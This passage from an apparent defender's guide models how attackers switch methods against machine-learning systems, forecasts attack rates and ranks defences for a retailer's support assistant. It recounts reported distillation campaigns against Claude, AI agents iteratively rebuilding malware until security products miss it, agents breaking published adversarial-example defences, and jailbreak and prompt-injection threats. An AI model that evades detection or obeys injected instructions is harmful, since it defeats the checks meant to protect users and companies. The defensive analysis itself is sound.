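Whether two months is acceptable depends on how long the group expects the new method to last. If shops usually block a new method within a month, the group would lose money by switching and might do better to keep using the weakened old method or attack someone else.

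Small attackers take longer to recover the cost of switching. Someone who makes only 100 attempts a month would gain \$350 a month by switching after the old method falls to 1%, and would need 57 months to repay \$20,000. Small attackers therefore have good reason to wait until somebody publishes the new method or sells it cheaply. If this is right, a profile should often show a few large groups switching soon after a defence appears and many small attackers following after publication. No one seems to have tested this prediction on attacks against machine learning systems.

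The model leaves out a lot, including that attackers don't know a method's success rate until they have tried it, that they can use two methods at once, and that some of them aren't after money. Defenders can rarely observe the switching cost $S$ directly, but they can sometimes put limits on it. If the group kept using the old method for six months after its success rate fell to 6%, it gave up \$60,000, so either switching costs more than that or the group didn't know about the new method.

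### A new defence

In Guerra and colleagues' spam archive, forged Outlook identifiers almost vanished after a filter began to detect them. The filter may have driven attackers away from this method, but the archive shows only that the decline came after detection began.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives more direct evidence. It describes an espionage group that Anthropic links to the Russian hackers known as Midnight Blizzard. The group had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malware. When a product did, the agents altered and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. The investigators could see that detection triggered the change, so they didn't have to infer the cause from timing. However, this is one company's account, and it is only indirect evidence about attacks on machine learning systems because it concerns attacks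 on ordinary computers.

Attackers can also respond to a defence with a small adjustment that an analyst might miss. *Adversarial classification* (2018), a later paper with the same main title as Dalvi and colleagues', gives the example of fraudsters who learn that a huge transaction attracts attention and switch to smaller, more frequent ones. This takes little effort, so they can do it quickly. A profile that counts fraudulent transactions would show a rise in attacks, although the fraudsters may be stealing no more than before.

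### A more valuable target

The best-documented recent case involves model extraction. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying abilities of its Claude models. According to its post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Everything in the following table is Anthropic's own attribution.

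| Company | Exchanges | What it tried to copy | Course of the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading of answers, for use in training; harmless replacements for politically sensitive questions | Synchronised traffic across accounts with shared payment methods |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by AI agents; coding and data analysis; computer use; computer vision | Hundreds of accounts of different types; in a later phase, targeted attempts to reconstruct Claude's reasoning |
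| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by AI agents; use and coordination of tools | Still under way when Anthropic detected it, before MiniMax had released the model it was training |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies got around this through proxy services, which resell access through large networks of accounts. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the extraction traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it, so the bans apparently didn't change the method.

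Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax's campaign was running. According to Anthropic, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The cost model would predict a quick response, because the new model was presumably more valuable to copy. MiniMax could also keep its accounts, proxies and prompts, so switching targets would have taken very little money or effort.

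Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in the attribution, based on internet addresses, details of the requests, and in some cases confirmation from other companies. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched MiniMax's timing to the company's public product plans. But the post contains no logs that outsiders could check, and it doesn't date the campaigns or name the new model. Under the grading for sighting records, it is a grade C source, which can't be used to set a first-used date. Anthropic also had an interest in the story, since it used the post to argue for export controls on advanced chips.

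None of the three companies had commented publicly or answered media requests when TechInformed reported the accusations. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described sceptical online commenters who brought up Anthropic's own disputes over training data. Anthropic had not announced any lawsuits.

The Chinese government replied in July to a separate accusation about Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3. Its Ministry of Commerce said that the US claims "lack any actual evidence" and apply a double standard, because US companies had distilled Chinese models too (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated by CSET, 2026). *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers also saw a lack of evidence. Some evidence does come from outside Anthropic. The Insider's *Белый дом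 обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* cites an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who found that Kimi K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers. This suggests that Claude's output was in the training data, but doesn't show how it got there.

Anthropic's later accusations involve larger numbers. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts to the Chinese company Alibaba. *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* (Kundu, 2026) reports that the exchanges ran from 22 April to 5 June, and that Anthropic alleged Alibaba wanted some of the abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, Mythos Preview. This would be another case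 of a valuable target attracting attackers, but Anthropic's allegation about Alibaba's aim is weaker evidence than a measured shift in traffic.

In September the figure for Alibaba was more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). This is about 1.6 million a day, compared with 0.6 million a day in the earlier figure. The two periods overlap, so adding the totals could count some exchanges twice. The daily figure may be higher partly because Anthropic had recognised more of the accounts by September.

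### A method that others can copy or buy

Publication mainly affects people who couldn't have developed a method themselves. The "DAN" jailbreaks that Shen, Chen and colleagues traced across forums are an example. Anthropic's September 2026 report may contain another. In November 2025, the company had documented a suspected state-sponsored group using AI to carry out largely autonomous cyberattacks. By the September report, it had found the same approach in every class of attacker it investigated, including individuals working alone. Free software now supplies much of what these attackers need.

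Publication may have caused the spread, but the models also became more capable in those months, which could have led several groups to the same idea independently. Anthropic describes the cases as its most notable and novel ones, so "every class" doesn't mean that most attackers work this way.

Methods can also spread through a market. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes resellers who relay customers' requests to model providers. Some use free credits or split one subscription among several users, and some may use accounts opened with stolen credit cards. Their customers don't have to create accounts or replace banned ones, which makes an extraction campaign easier to start. However, some resellers pass requests for an expensive model to a cheaper one, so anyone training on the answers would be copying the wrong model. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models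 Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports Anthropic's allegation that SenseTime trained on Claude transcripts bought from data vendors, which would have saved it from collecting them itself.

Publishing a method may not be enough to make attackers adopt it. The refund group in the table above has no reason to adopt a free method that earns less than its old one. This could be why Google found no significant use of the data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025. When a published method stays unused, the team should check whether an older method still works well, because a defence against the older one could make the published one attractive.

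### Automation

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures whether AI agents can break defences without human help. The defences protect image classifiers against small alterations that make them mislabel a picture. The researchers started from 612,495 papers and ended up with 51 working implementations of published defences, since most of the code they tried no longer ran. They added 24 defences from a self-study course by Carlini and Alex Kurakin, which presents published defences in simplified, easy-to-analyse code.

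An agent received the code of a defence and 1,000 images, and had to write a program that altered the images within a fixed limit. The agent succeeded if the classifier's accuracy fell to less than half its normal level. General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. The researchers then built an agent that worked in four stages, starting with getting the defended model to run and ending with refining an attack step by step.

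| Model running the agent | Course exercises broken | Published defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 of 24 (75%) | 6 or 9 of 51 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 of 24 (54%) | 11 of 51 (22%) |

The paper gives both figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on published defences, without explaining the difference. By either figure, success on tidy exercises poorly predicted success on real research code. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that the old version doesn't have.

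An attempt on one defence cost between 51 cents and \$3.74, depending on the model. If the published defences cost as much to attack as the exercises, each one that Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke cost roughly \$3–4. At that price, an attacker with many possible targets can tolerate a high failure rate. Similar savings would change the decision of the small attacker who needed 57 months to earn back \$20,000. If an agent could develop the new method for \$100, the attacker would earn that back in nine days.

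These results are from early 2025, and agents have improved since, so the success rates are probably too low for current models. Carlini and colleagues pointed out that agents had gone from 4% to 55% on a test of programming ability in less than a year. Other researchers had already published attacks that broke some of the defences, which could have helped the agents. Carlini and colleagues doubt that it did, because giving an agent the relevant attack paper made no significant difference.

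The espionage group with the self-repairing malware is more recent evidence, since its agents were evading deployed security products. Anthropic concludes that a capable attacker could now, "at least in theory", get around detections faster than defenders develop them. If that happens in practice, a new defence will cause a much shorter dip in the profile than it used to, and a team that reviews its figures every quarter may miss it.

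### Testing a suspected cause

Suppose the retailer installs a new defence against jailbreaks on 1 July. Attempts fall from 150 in June to 90 in July, with a million requests in each month. The retailer also runs an assistant for trade customers, which handles a million requests a month and doesn't get the defence. Attempts fall there too.

| | June | July | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
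| Main assistant, with the defence from 1 July | 150 | 90 | 0.60 | 0.46 to 0.78 |
| Trade assistant, without it | 120 | 96 | 0.80 | 0.61 to 1.05 |
| Main assistant relative to trade assistant | | | 0.75 | 0.52 to 1.09 |

The main assistant's figures alone suggest that the defence drove away 40% of attempts. But if whatever reduced attempts on the trade assistant had the same effect on the main one, the defence accounts for a fall of only 25%, since 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. The uncertainty is also larger, because all four counts contribute to it:

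$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{150} + \frac{1}{90} + \frac{1}{120} + \frac{1}{96}} \approx 0.19.$$

The interval includes 1, so the defence may have had no effect on attempts. With six months of data on each side and the same rates, the interval would shrink to 0.64–0.87. But over a longer period, other events are more likely to affect the number of attempts.

Economists call this comparison difference-in-differences. It assumes that the two assistants would have changed by the same proportion without the defence. The team can check this by pretending that the defence arrived on 1 May and comparing April with May. The relative ratio should then be close to 1. If it's 0.75 again, the assistants were already changing by different proportions before the defence arrived, and the July result is little evidence that the defence had an effect.

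The defence also must not affect the control. If frustrated customers moved from the main assistant to the trade assistant, attempts there would rise and the comparison would exaggerate the defence's effect. A team without a second system can switch the defence on for a random half of customer accounts, although anyone with several accounts may notice the difference and use the unprotected ones.

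Then the team should list everything else that changed around 1 July, including any changes to the detector. The retailer might have tightened its refund policy that week, the model's provider might have updated the model, or a popular jailbreak forum might have closed. A shared calendar of such events takes little work to keep but is very hard to reconstruct a year later.

Anthropic's account of MiniMax passes only part of this test. It covers MiniMax's behavior before and after the new model's release, and the 24-hour gap leaves little time for other causes. But ordinary customers also try new models on the day they come out, and Anthropic didn't publish figures for them. If heavy users of Claude for coding also moved half of their traffic that day, MiniMax's shift would show that it wanted the best model available, as they did, and would be little evidence about extraction in particular.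 A similar shift at each later release, with none in between, would be stronger evidence that new models cause these shifts.

Moonshot's change of methods is harder to explain. Anthropic wrote in a February post that highly repetitive prompts were a hallmark of extraction. In September, according to The Straits Times, Anthropic accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of sending live customer conversations through Claude and training on the answers. The Free Press Journal reports that Moonshot allegedly used 5,380 accounts for more than 23 million exchanges between May and July. Real conversations are much less repetitive, so the two companies may have changed methods because Anthropic had caught them.

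But other things happened in between. According to The Insider, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began exchanging data on copying attempts in April, and Moonshot was about to release Kimi K3. Moonshot may also have found that real questions made better training data, or wanted to give its customers better answers than its own model could.

Xiaomi provides a rough control. Anthropic didn't name it in the February post, but in September accused it of doing much the same as Moonshot and DeepSeek. This is only weak evidence against public exposure as the cause, because Anthropic may have banned Xiaomi's accounts earlier without saying so. A profile of these campaigns should therefore list the February post under preceding events and leave the cause open.

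## Forecasting which methods come next

The retailer expects its support assistant to handle 4 million requests in the third quarter and wants to know how many attacks to prepare for. It can make a forecast without knowing why jailbreaks became rarer or whether injections really became more common. The table lists five approaches, from least to most demanding.

| Approach | What it needs |
|---|---|
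| Assume no change | The latest use rate and the expected exposure |
| Extend the trend | Use rates for several periods, all measured in the same way |
| Condition on an event | Dated records of what followed similar events, and the chance that the event will happen |
| Ask experts for probabilities | Precise questions with closing dates, and the experts' scores on earlier questions |
| Write scenarios for unseen methods | Knowledge of what the system can do and what attackers could gain from it, but no counts |

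### No change or more of the same

After correction for the detector's recall, the injection rate in the second quarter was 25 per million requests, 1.25 times the first-quarter rate. If the rate stays the same, the next 4 million requests will include 100 injections. If it rises by the same factor again, it will reach 31.25 per million, or 125 injections. The jailbreak rate was 150 per million, 0.75 times the first-quarter rate. The same number of requests will include 600 jailbreaks if that rate stays the same, or 450 if it falls by the same factor again.

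Both forecasts need an interval. Let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be the numbers of attempts logged in the two past quarters, and $n_3$ the number that the team should log next quarter if the forecast is right. An approximate 95% interval comes from dividing and multiplying the forecast by $e^{1.96\,s}$, where

$$s_{\text{no change}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_2} + \frac{1}{n_3}}, \qquad s_{\text{trend}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{4}{n_2} + \frac{1}{n_3}}.$$

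| | No change | 95% interval | Trend | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injections | 100 | 72 to 140 | 125 | 62 to 251 |
| Jailbreaks | 600 | 531 to 678 | 450 | 358 to 566 |

The trend intervals are wider because the trend forecast uses the second-quarter rate twice, once as its starting point and once to calculate the growth. If that quarter was unusually high by chance, extending the trend makes the error larger. For injections, the trend interval contains the whole of the no-change interval, so the team has little reason to prefer the trend. The fall in jailbreaks was clearer, but two points always fit a line perfectly and can't show whether it will continue. A cautious compromise is to extend half the trend, which gives about 112 injections and 525 jailbreaks. (If attempts come in bursts, all these intervals are too narrow.)

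Extraction campaigns rose from one a quarter to two. If they kept doubling every quarter, there would be 32 a quarter within a year, but a forecast based on one additional campaign could be badly wrong. A trend deserves suspicion if it is reported without an uncertainty interval, or if leaving out a single period would change it completely.

### Events, experts and scenarios

Suppose a popular forum might publish a new prompt for getting refunds. The team thinks this has a 30% chance of happening next quarter, and jailbreak attempts doubled after two similar posts in the past. The expected number of jailbreaks is then

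$$0.3 \times 1{,}200 + 0.7 \times 600 = 780.$$

However, the real number will probably be near either 600 or 1,200, so the team should report both figures and the 30%. Two past posts are also weak evidence for the doubling.

Experts are most useful where there are few recorded attacks to count, as with extraction. The questions put to them need to be precise enough for staff to settle, such as "Will we confirm by 30 September that text on a web page made the assistant pay a refund?" rather than "Will injections get more dangerous?" It helps if the experts write down their probabilities separately before discussing them, so that the first speaker doesn't influence the others.

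Scenarios cover methods that nobody has yet used against the system. A spam team in 2004 had no counts of spam with text inside images, but it could have asked what a sender would do once word filters became good enough. The retailer might write a scenario in which a product page plants a false refund policy in the assistant's memory. MITRE's catalogue of attacks already lists memory poisoning, so the team could name a change in that entry's maturity level as an early sign. A scenario becomes a forecast when someone attaches a probability and a closing date to it.

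### Scoring the forecasts

Suppose that by the end of the quarter the detector has logged 88 injections and the team has logged 520 jailbreaks. At 80% recall, the 88 logged injections imply 110 real ones.

| | Actual number | Error of no change | Error of trend | Trend error relative to no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injections | 110 | 10 | 15 | 1.50 |
| Jailbreaks | 520 | 80 | 70 | 0.88 |

A ratio below 1 means the trend forecast was more accurate than the no-change forecast. Here each approach was more accurate once, which is too little evidence to choose between them. After several quarters, the team can add up each approach's errors for one attack method and take the ratio of the totals. Combining injections and jailbreaks would be a mistake, because jailbreaks are so much more numerous that their errors would determine the result.

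The team should also score forecasts of the injection rate separately from forecasts of traffic. If the assistant had handled 5 million requests and received 125 injections, the trend forecast of 125 would look perfect. But the rate would have been 25 per million, the same rate used in the no-change forecast.

For yes-or-no questions, the usual measure is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

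$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - o_i)^2.$$

| Question for the quarter | Forecast | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will jailbreaks stay below 150 per million? | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Will there be an extraction campaign? | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| Will a web page make the assistant pay a refund? | 10% | No | 0.01 |

The score is 0.06. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. For rare events, a forecaster with no skill can score much lower than 0.25 by always answering the base rate. If an event happens 4% of the time, always answering 4% gives about 0.04, so a team needs to compare its own score with the base-rate score.

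### The Exploit Prediction Scoring System

The best-developed forecasts of attacker behaviour concern ordinary software. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that each flaw in the public CVE register will be exploited. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019) introduced the first version in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*. It used 16 facts about each flaw to forecast exploitation in the twelve months after the flaw became public, and was simple enough to run in a spreadsheet. Practitioners found a year too long because they usually decide what to patch in the next monthly cycle. Since the second version, EPSS has forecast exploitation over the next 30 days and updated its scores daily.

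The third version is the best documented. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues describe it in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023). They trained it on 1,477 variables, including the flaw's age, the software's maker, mentions on Twitter and whether anyone had published code to exploit it. Four organisations supplied data from their networks of sensors and decoys. The data contained 6.4 million dated observations of attempts to exploit flaws from July 2016 to the end of 2022. The attempts targeted 12,243 flaws, or 6.4% of the 192,035 published. An attempt counts even if it fails or the target doesn't have the flaw.

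To test the model, the researchers trained it on data up to 31 October 2022, scored every flaw as of 1 December, and checked which ones attackers tried to exploit by 30 December. The model gave 3.5% of the flaws a score of at least 36%. Attackers tried to exploit 78.5% of these, and those targeted flaws made up 67.8% of all the flaws attackers tried to exploit that month.

The usual alternative is to patch by severity. Patching every flaw rated "high" or "critical" would have covered 82.1% of exploited flaws, but it would have meant patching 58.1% of all published flaws. Using EPSS to choose what to patch could reach the same coverage by patching 7.3% of published flaws.

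EPSS had a Brier score of 0.0162, which Jacobs and colleagues call "objectively very low". Attackers exploited about 4% of flaws that month, so forecasting a 4% chance for every flaw would have scored about 0.04. EPSS scored less than half of that, which is a good result but less impressive than 0.0162 looks on its own.

In *EPSS V5 Is Here*, Empirical Security, which trains the model, announced a fifth version for 15 June 2026. It scored 0.633, compared with 0.514 for the fourth version on the same data, on a measure where a random guess scores about 0.025 and a perfect model scores 1. The third version's score of 0.78 on a similar measure in 2023 doesn't mean that EPSS got worse, because the definition of exploitation has changed since then. According to Empirical Security's *EPSS*, the fourth version added malware activity to the sightings it counts as exploitation, which probably shifted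 the scores. Almost 8,000 flaws had evidence of exploitation in December 2022, compared with around 12,000 a month by the time of Jacobs (2025), *Introducing EPSS Version 4*. Some of that increase may come from the new data rather than from attackers.

A team that plans by the quarter has to convert the 30-day probability. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) gives a formula for a year, which for 90 days becomes

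$$P_{90} = 1 - (1 - P_{30})^{3}.$$

A 2% chance of exploitation in 30 days becomes 5.9% in 90 days if the chance stays the same each month and the months are independent. Those assumptions are doubtful for a flaw whose exploit code appeared yesterday.

### Whether it would work for attacks on models

EPSS can already help with ordinary software flaws in AI products. The flaw behind the one-click attack on the AI agent OpenClaw has a CVE number, so it should have a score. But EPSS's sensors mainly detect network attacks on public-facing machines, so they may miss attacks on a program that runs on someone's own computer. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out that EPSS also doesn't account for a company's own protections or the damage an attack would do.

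Jailbreaks and injections are harder to forecast than flaws in the CVE register. A registered flaw keeps its number, and a patch usually fixes it. A jailbreak can return with different wording, and it may work on one version of a model but not the next. Forecasters would first have to group the attacks, as Shen, Chen and colleagues did with jailbreak prompts, and a different grouping rule would produce different forecasts.

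Forecasters of attacks on machine learning also have far less data. EPSS drew on 12,243 exploited flaws, while the highest published count of case studies in MITRE ATLAS is 57, and some of those are exercises. With so few cases, a model with 1,477 variables would memorise them.

A list of methods that attackers are confirmed to have used, such as the techniques that ATLAS marks "realized", is a poor substitute for a forecast. The US government keeps a comparable list of software flaws known to have been exploited. In a test by Jacobs and colleagues, that list contained only 5.9% of the flaws that attackers tried to exploit in December 2022.

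EPSS was possible because several organisations agreed to pool dated sightings. Companies that run language models could also pool daily counts for each group of methods, including groups that nobody used that day. The first version of EPSS used only 16 variables, so a small version for attacks on models might be feasible after a few years of such data. Until then, the retailer will get more from its own logs and a forecast that assumes no change.

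### Forecasts three years ahead

In *A holistic and proactive approach to forecasting cyber threats*, Almahmoud, Yoo and colleagues (2023) tried to forecast attacks on models over a much longer period. They counted 42 types of attack in 36 countries each month from July 2011 to March 2022, mostly using Hackmageddon, a public list of about 15,000 major incidents. They also used the number of scientific papers that mention each attack, tweets about wars, and public holidays. For each type of attack, they trained a neural network that forecasts one month, then uses that forecast to produce the next, for 36 months.

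The back-test covered April 2019 to March 2022. The average error was 0.25, where 0 is perfect. The error was 0.03 for botnets (networks of hijacked computers), 0.37 for adversarial attacks and 0.46 for data poisoning. An error of 0.46 could mean that forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.7, but it could also include a penalty of 0.3, which the researchers added when the forecast curve was much flatter than the real one.

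Even these figures are probably too favourable. The researchers tried 60 combinations of settings for each model and kept the one with the lowest error over those same three years, so the test period was no longer unseen data.

*Forecasting Cyber Threats and Pertinent Mitigation Technologies* (Almahmoud, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that forecasts 26 growing threats together with 98 defensive technologies and learns which series help to predict which others. The researchers used separate data for training, choosing settings and testing. On the test data, the model's total absolute error was 78% of the error from always forecasting each series' average, compared with 87% for ARIMA, a standard statistical method for extending a series. The average is harder to beat than it sounds because it is calculated from the test period itself, so no real forecaster could know it in advance.

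Still, the evidence is thin. The data cover 138 months, with only about 40 used for testing. The few 36-month forecasts that fit in the test period overlap almost entirely, so the researchers have in effect tested the model on one three-year period. They also compared five versions of the final model on the test data and highlighted the best. The reported errors are averages over all the series, including the defensive technologies, so they don't show how well the model forecasts adversarial attacks. The researchers also didn't compare the model with a no-change forecast.

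Khalifa University's *Strategic AI predicts cyberattacks long before the strike* claims that the forecasts were "within 10%" of what happened. The paper's measures compare the model with an average, so they can't support such a claim.

It is also unclear whether the forecasts for attacks on models cover actual attacks or research papers about them. Almahmoud and colleagues note that the number of scientific papers can stand in for incidents when an attack type is missing from Hackmageddon. If they did this for data poisoning, they forecast how much researchers would write about it. The 2023 study predicted that growth in adversarial attacks would probably slow after 2022, a prediction that would be much less interesting if it were about papers rather than attacks.

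The 2023 forecasts covered the period up to March 2025 and the later ones up to December 2025, so anyone with the incident counts can now check their accuracy. The retailer has no good reason to base a budget on them until someone does.

### Forecasts in words

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) relies on expert judgement to forecast threats. Its May 2025 report, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, draws on classified intelligence, industry knowledge and academic work. The report expresses each judgement in fixed terms such as "almost certainly", "highly likely", "realistic possibility" and "remote chance", each of which stands for a range of probabilities.

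Most of the assessment is about attackers who use AI against ordinary computers. On attacks against AI systems, NCSC judges that attackers will almost certainly exploit the growing connections between AI and companies' other systems. It says attackers can already reach those other systems through direct prompt injection, indirect prompt injection, software flaws and supply chain attacks. The retailer's assistant, which reads web pages and can pay refunds, is connected in this way. The assessment doesn't rank the four techniques or estimate how common they will become, so the retailer can't use it to decide whether to expect 100 injections or 125.

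The graded words make the forecasts easier to score than ordinary prose, but only if the event is clearly defined. NCSC considered fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyberattacks unlikely up to 2027. Six months later, Anthropic reported largely autonomous attacks. It is unclear whether these count against the forecast, because it doesn't define how much human involvement "fully automated" allows or what makes an attack "advanced". If "unlikely" means 30%, the forecast's Brier score is 0.49 if the event happened and 0.09 if it didn't.

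A team that uses such an assessment can rewrite the relevant judgements as questions about its own system. "Attackers will almost certainly exploit this" could become "By 31 December 2027, will an injection in a web page give someone access to our customer database?" The team should estimate a new probability for this question, because an event that is almost certain somewhere in the country may be very unlikely at one retailer.

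### When a forecast changes the outcome

Suppose the no-change forecast of 600 jailbreak attempts leads the retailer to require proof of purchase before every refund, and only 300 attempts follow. By the usual scoring, the forecast was wrong by 300, although it may have accurately predicted what would have happened without the new rule. The team should therefore record in advance how many attempts it expects with the rule and without it. If the retailer's assistant for trade customers doesn't get the new rule and attempts there hold steady, the original forecast was probably sound.

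Fraudsters who give up on jailbreaks may move to injections, and then the forecast for injections will also be wrong. When several forecasts start to go wrong soon after the same defence goes live, some too high and others too low, attackers may be switching methods in this way. The next forecast should then use only the rates since that date, even though this leaves less data.

Another weakness of public forecasts is that attackers can read them. EPSS scores are free to download, so an attacker could look for flaws with low scores, hoping nobody has patched them. Someone could also try to distort the scores. The third version of EPSS counted Twitter mentions without filtering out automated posts, so a few hundred fake accounts might have made a harmless flaw look urgent. The retailer can keep its own forecasts private, but attackers will still notice the defences it builds based on them.

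## Ranking defences by the profile

At the start of the third quarter, the retailer is considering three defences for its support assistant. With *refund confirmation*, the assistant can't pay a refund until a separate program has matched the refund to a real order. This would stop most refunds triggered by instructions hidden in web pages. *Account linking* groups accounts that share payment details or internet addresses, so staff notice when many of them are copying the model together. A *jailbreak filter* checks each customer's message for known tricks.

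Before ranking the defences, the team has to work out what each attack costs and how much of that cost each defence would save. The filter may not be the best defence to buy, even though jailbreaks are by far the most common of the three attacks.

### The basic sum

Let $N$ be the expected number of attempts in a quarter, $p$ the share that succeed and $v$ the average loss from a success. The expected quarterly loss is $N p v$.

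| | Attempts a quarter | Success rate | Loss per success (dollars) | Loss a quarter (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | 125 | 4% | 5,000 | 25,000 |
| Jailbreak | 450 | 2% | 200 | 1,800 |
| Model extraction | 2 | 30% | 120,000 | 72,000 |

The injection and jailbreak counts are the trend forecasts from earlier, and the number of extraction campaigns is held constant. Jailbreaks make up 78% of the attempts but less than 2% of the losses.

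If a defence stops a share $e$ of the loss, costs $C$ and takes $w$ weeks to build, its net benefit over the next $H$ weeks is

$$\text{net benefit} = e N p v \times \frac{H - w}{13} - C,$$

because a quarter has 13 weeks and the defence saves nothing until it is ready.

| | Cost (dollars) | Ready after | Share of loss stopped | Net benefit, first quarter (dollars) | Net benefit, first year (dollars) |
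|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund confirmation | 8,000 | 2 weeks | 80% | 8,923 | 68,923 |
| Account linking | 20,000 | 10 weeks | 50% | −11,692 | 96,308 |
| Jailbreak filter | 5,000 | At once | 50% | −4,100 | −1,400 |

Refund confirmation saves \$20,000 in a full quarter. In the first quarter it works for only 11 of the 13 weeks, so it saves \$16,923, or \$8,923 after its cost. Account linking saves \$36,000 in a full quarter but is ready for only the last three weeks of the first one. A team that judged defences by the first quarter alone would reject account linking, although it has the highest net benefit over the year.

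The jailbreak filter saves \$900 a quarter, so it doesn't repay its cost within the year even if it's ready on the first day. Under the no-change forecast of 600 jailbreaks, it would save \$4,800 in a year, which is still less than it costs.

The profile gives only the number of attempts. The success rate has to come from tests or past incidents, and the loss per success from the company's accounts. If any of these figures is off by a factor of two, so is the expected loss. The \$120,000 for a copied model is probably the least reliable figure in the table, because most of that loss is future sales that a cheaper rival might take.

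*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a similar calculation for the risks of AI in general, which combines attempts per attacker per year, the chance of success and the damage from each success. Experts estimate ranges for the uncertain values, and the model draws from those ranges many times to get a distribution of possible losses. The retailer could do the same in a spreadsheet and report how often each defence ranks first.

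*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides an attack into steps, each with its own chance of success. For the retailer, hidden text might survive the software that cleans up web pages in 50% of cases, the model might obey it in 20% of those, and the refund might go through in 40% of those, which gives the 4% in the table. Refund confirmation would cut the last figure from 40% to 8%. This breakdown shows which step a defence acts on, but it doesn't capture optional steps that only improve an attacker's chances, a limitation noted in the paper.

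MITRE plans to rank attacks on ordinary computers without counting the loss each attack causes. Sundar (2026) writes in *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function* that MITRE will score techniques by how often security companies report them and how much defenders can do about them, among other things. There will be no fixed list, so that each organisation can apply the scores to its own situation. A company that used only these two scores could still produce a ranking like one that puts jailbreaks first.

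### What would change the order

The order of the top two defences depends heavily on the number of extraction campaigns. With one campaign a quarter instead of two, the net benefit of account linking over the year falls from \$96,308 to \$38,154, below that of refund confirmation. The two defences have equal net benefit at about 1.5 campaigns a quarter. The retailer logged one campaign in the first quarter and two in the second, an average of 1.5, so its data don't show which defence has the higher net benefit.

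Refund confirmation is worth building at both ends of the interval for the injection forecast, which ran from 62 to 251 attempts a quarter. The net benefit would be \$30,154 if the rate stayed at 62 for the whole year, and \$146,462 if it stayed at 251.

Attackers may also learn to get around a defence. Suppose refund confirmation stops 80% of injection losses in the first quarter, but attackers halve its effect each quarter, to 40%, 20% and 10%. It then saves \$16,923, \$10,000, \$5,000 and \$2,500, and the net benefit over the year is only \$26,423. Account linking would then have the higher net benefit even with one campaign a quarter, unless attackers also learned to use separate payment details for each account. The team should therefore assume a rate of decline for every defence. Tests against adaptive attackers can give a rough estimate of that rate.

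If the retailer can build both defences at once, the order doesn't matter, because they prevent different losses. If the same two engineers have to build one after the other, the yearly figures turn out to be a poor guide to which should come first:

| Built first | Refund confirmation ready after | Account linking ready after | Total net benefit over the year (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund confirmation | 2 weeks | 12 weeks | 159,692 |
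| Account linking | 12 weeks | 10 weeks | 149,846 |

Refund confirmation should come first even with two extraction campaigns a quarter. Building it first delays account linking by two weeks, which costs \$5,538. The reverse order delays refund confirmation by ten weeks, which costs \$15,385. The team can rank defences by dividing each one's weekly saving by the weeks it takes to build, then start with the highest result. By this rule, account linking would come first only with at least six campaigns a quarter, so the team doesn't need to know whether the true number is one or two.

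The sum leaves out the harm a defence does to honest customers. If refund confirmation wrongly delayed 500 refunds a quarter and each delay cost \$10 in staff time, the quarterly saving would fall from \$20,000 to \$15,000. The team can subtract such costs in the same way as attack losses. For a jailbreak filter that blocks ordinary complaints, these costs could easily exceed the benefit.

### A profile that changed defences

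Anthropic has published an account of how it used records of attacker behaviour to change its defences. The attackers misused its Claude models to attack other people's computers, so the account isn't a profile of attacks on models, but it shows how a defender might decide whether to prioritise common techniques or dangerous ones.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail about the activity. They summarised each account's activity, extracted the techniques from the summaries and matched them to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 different techniques.

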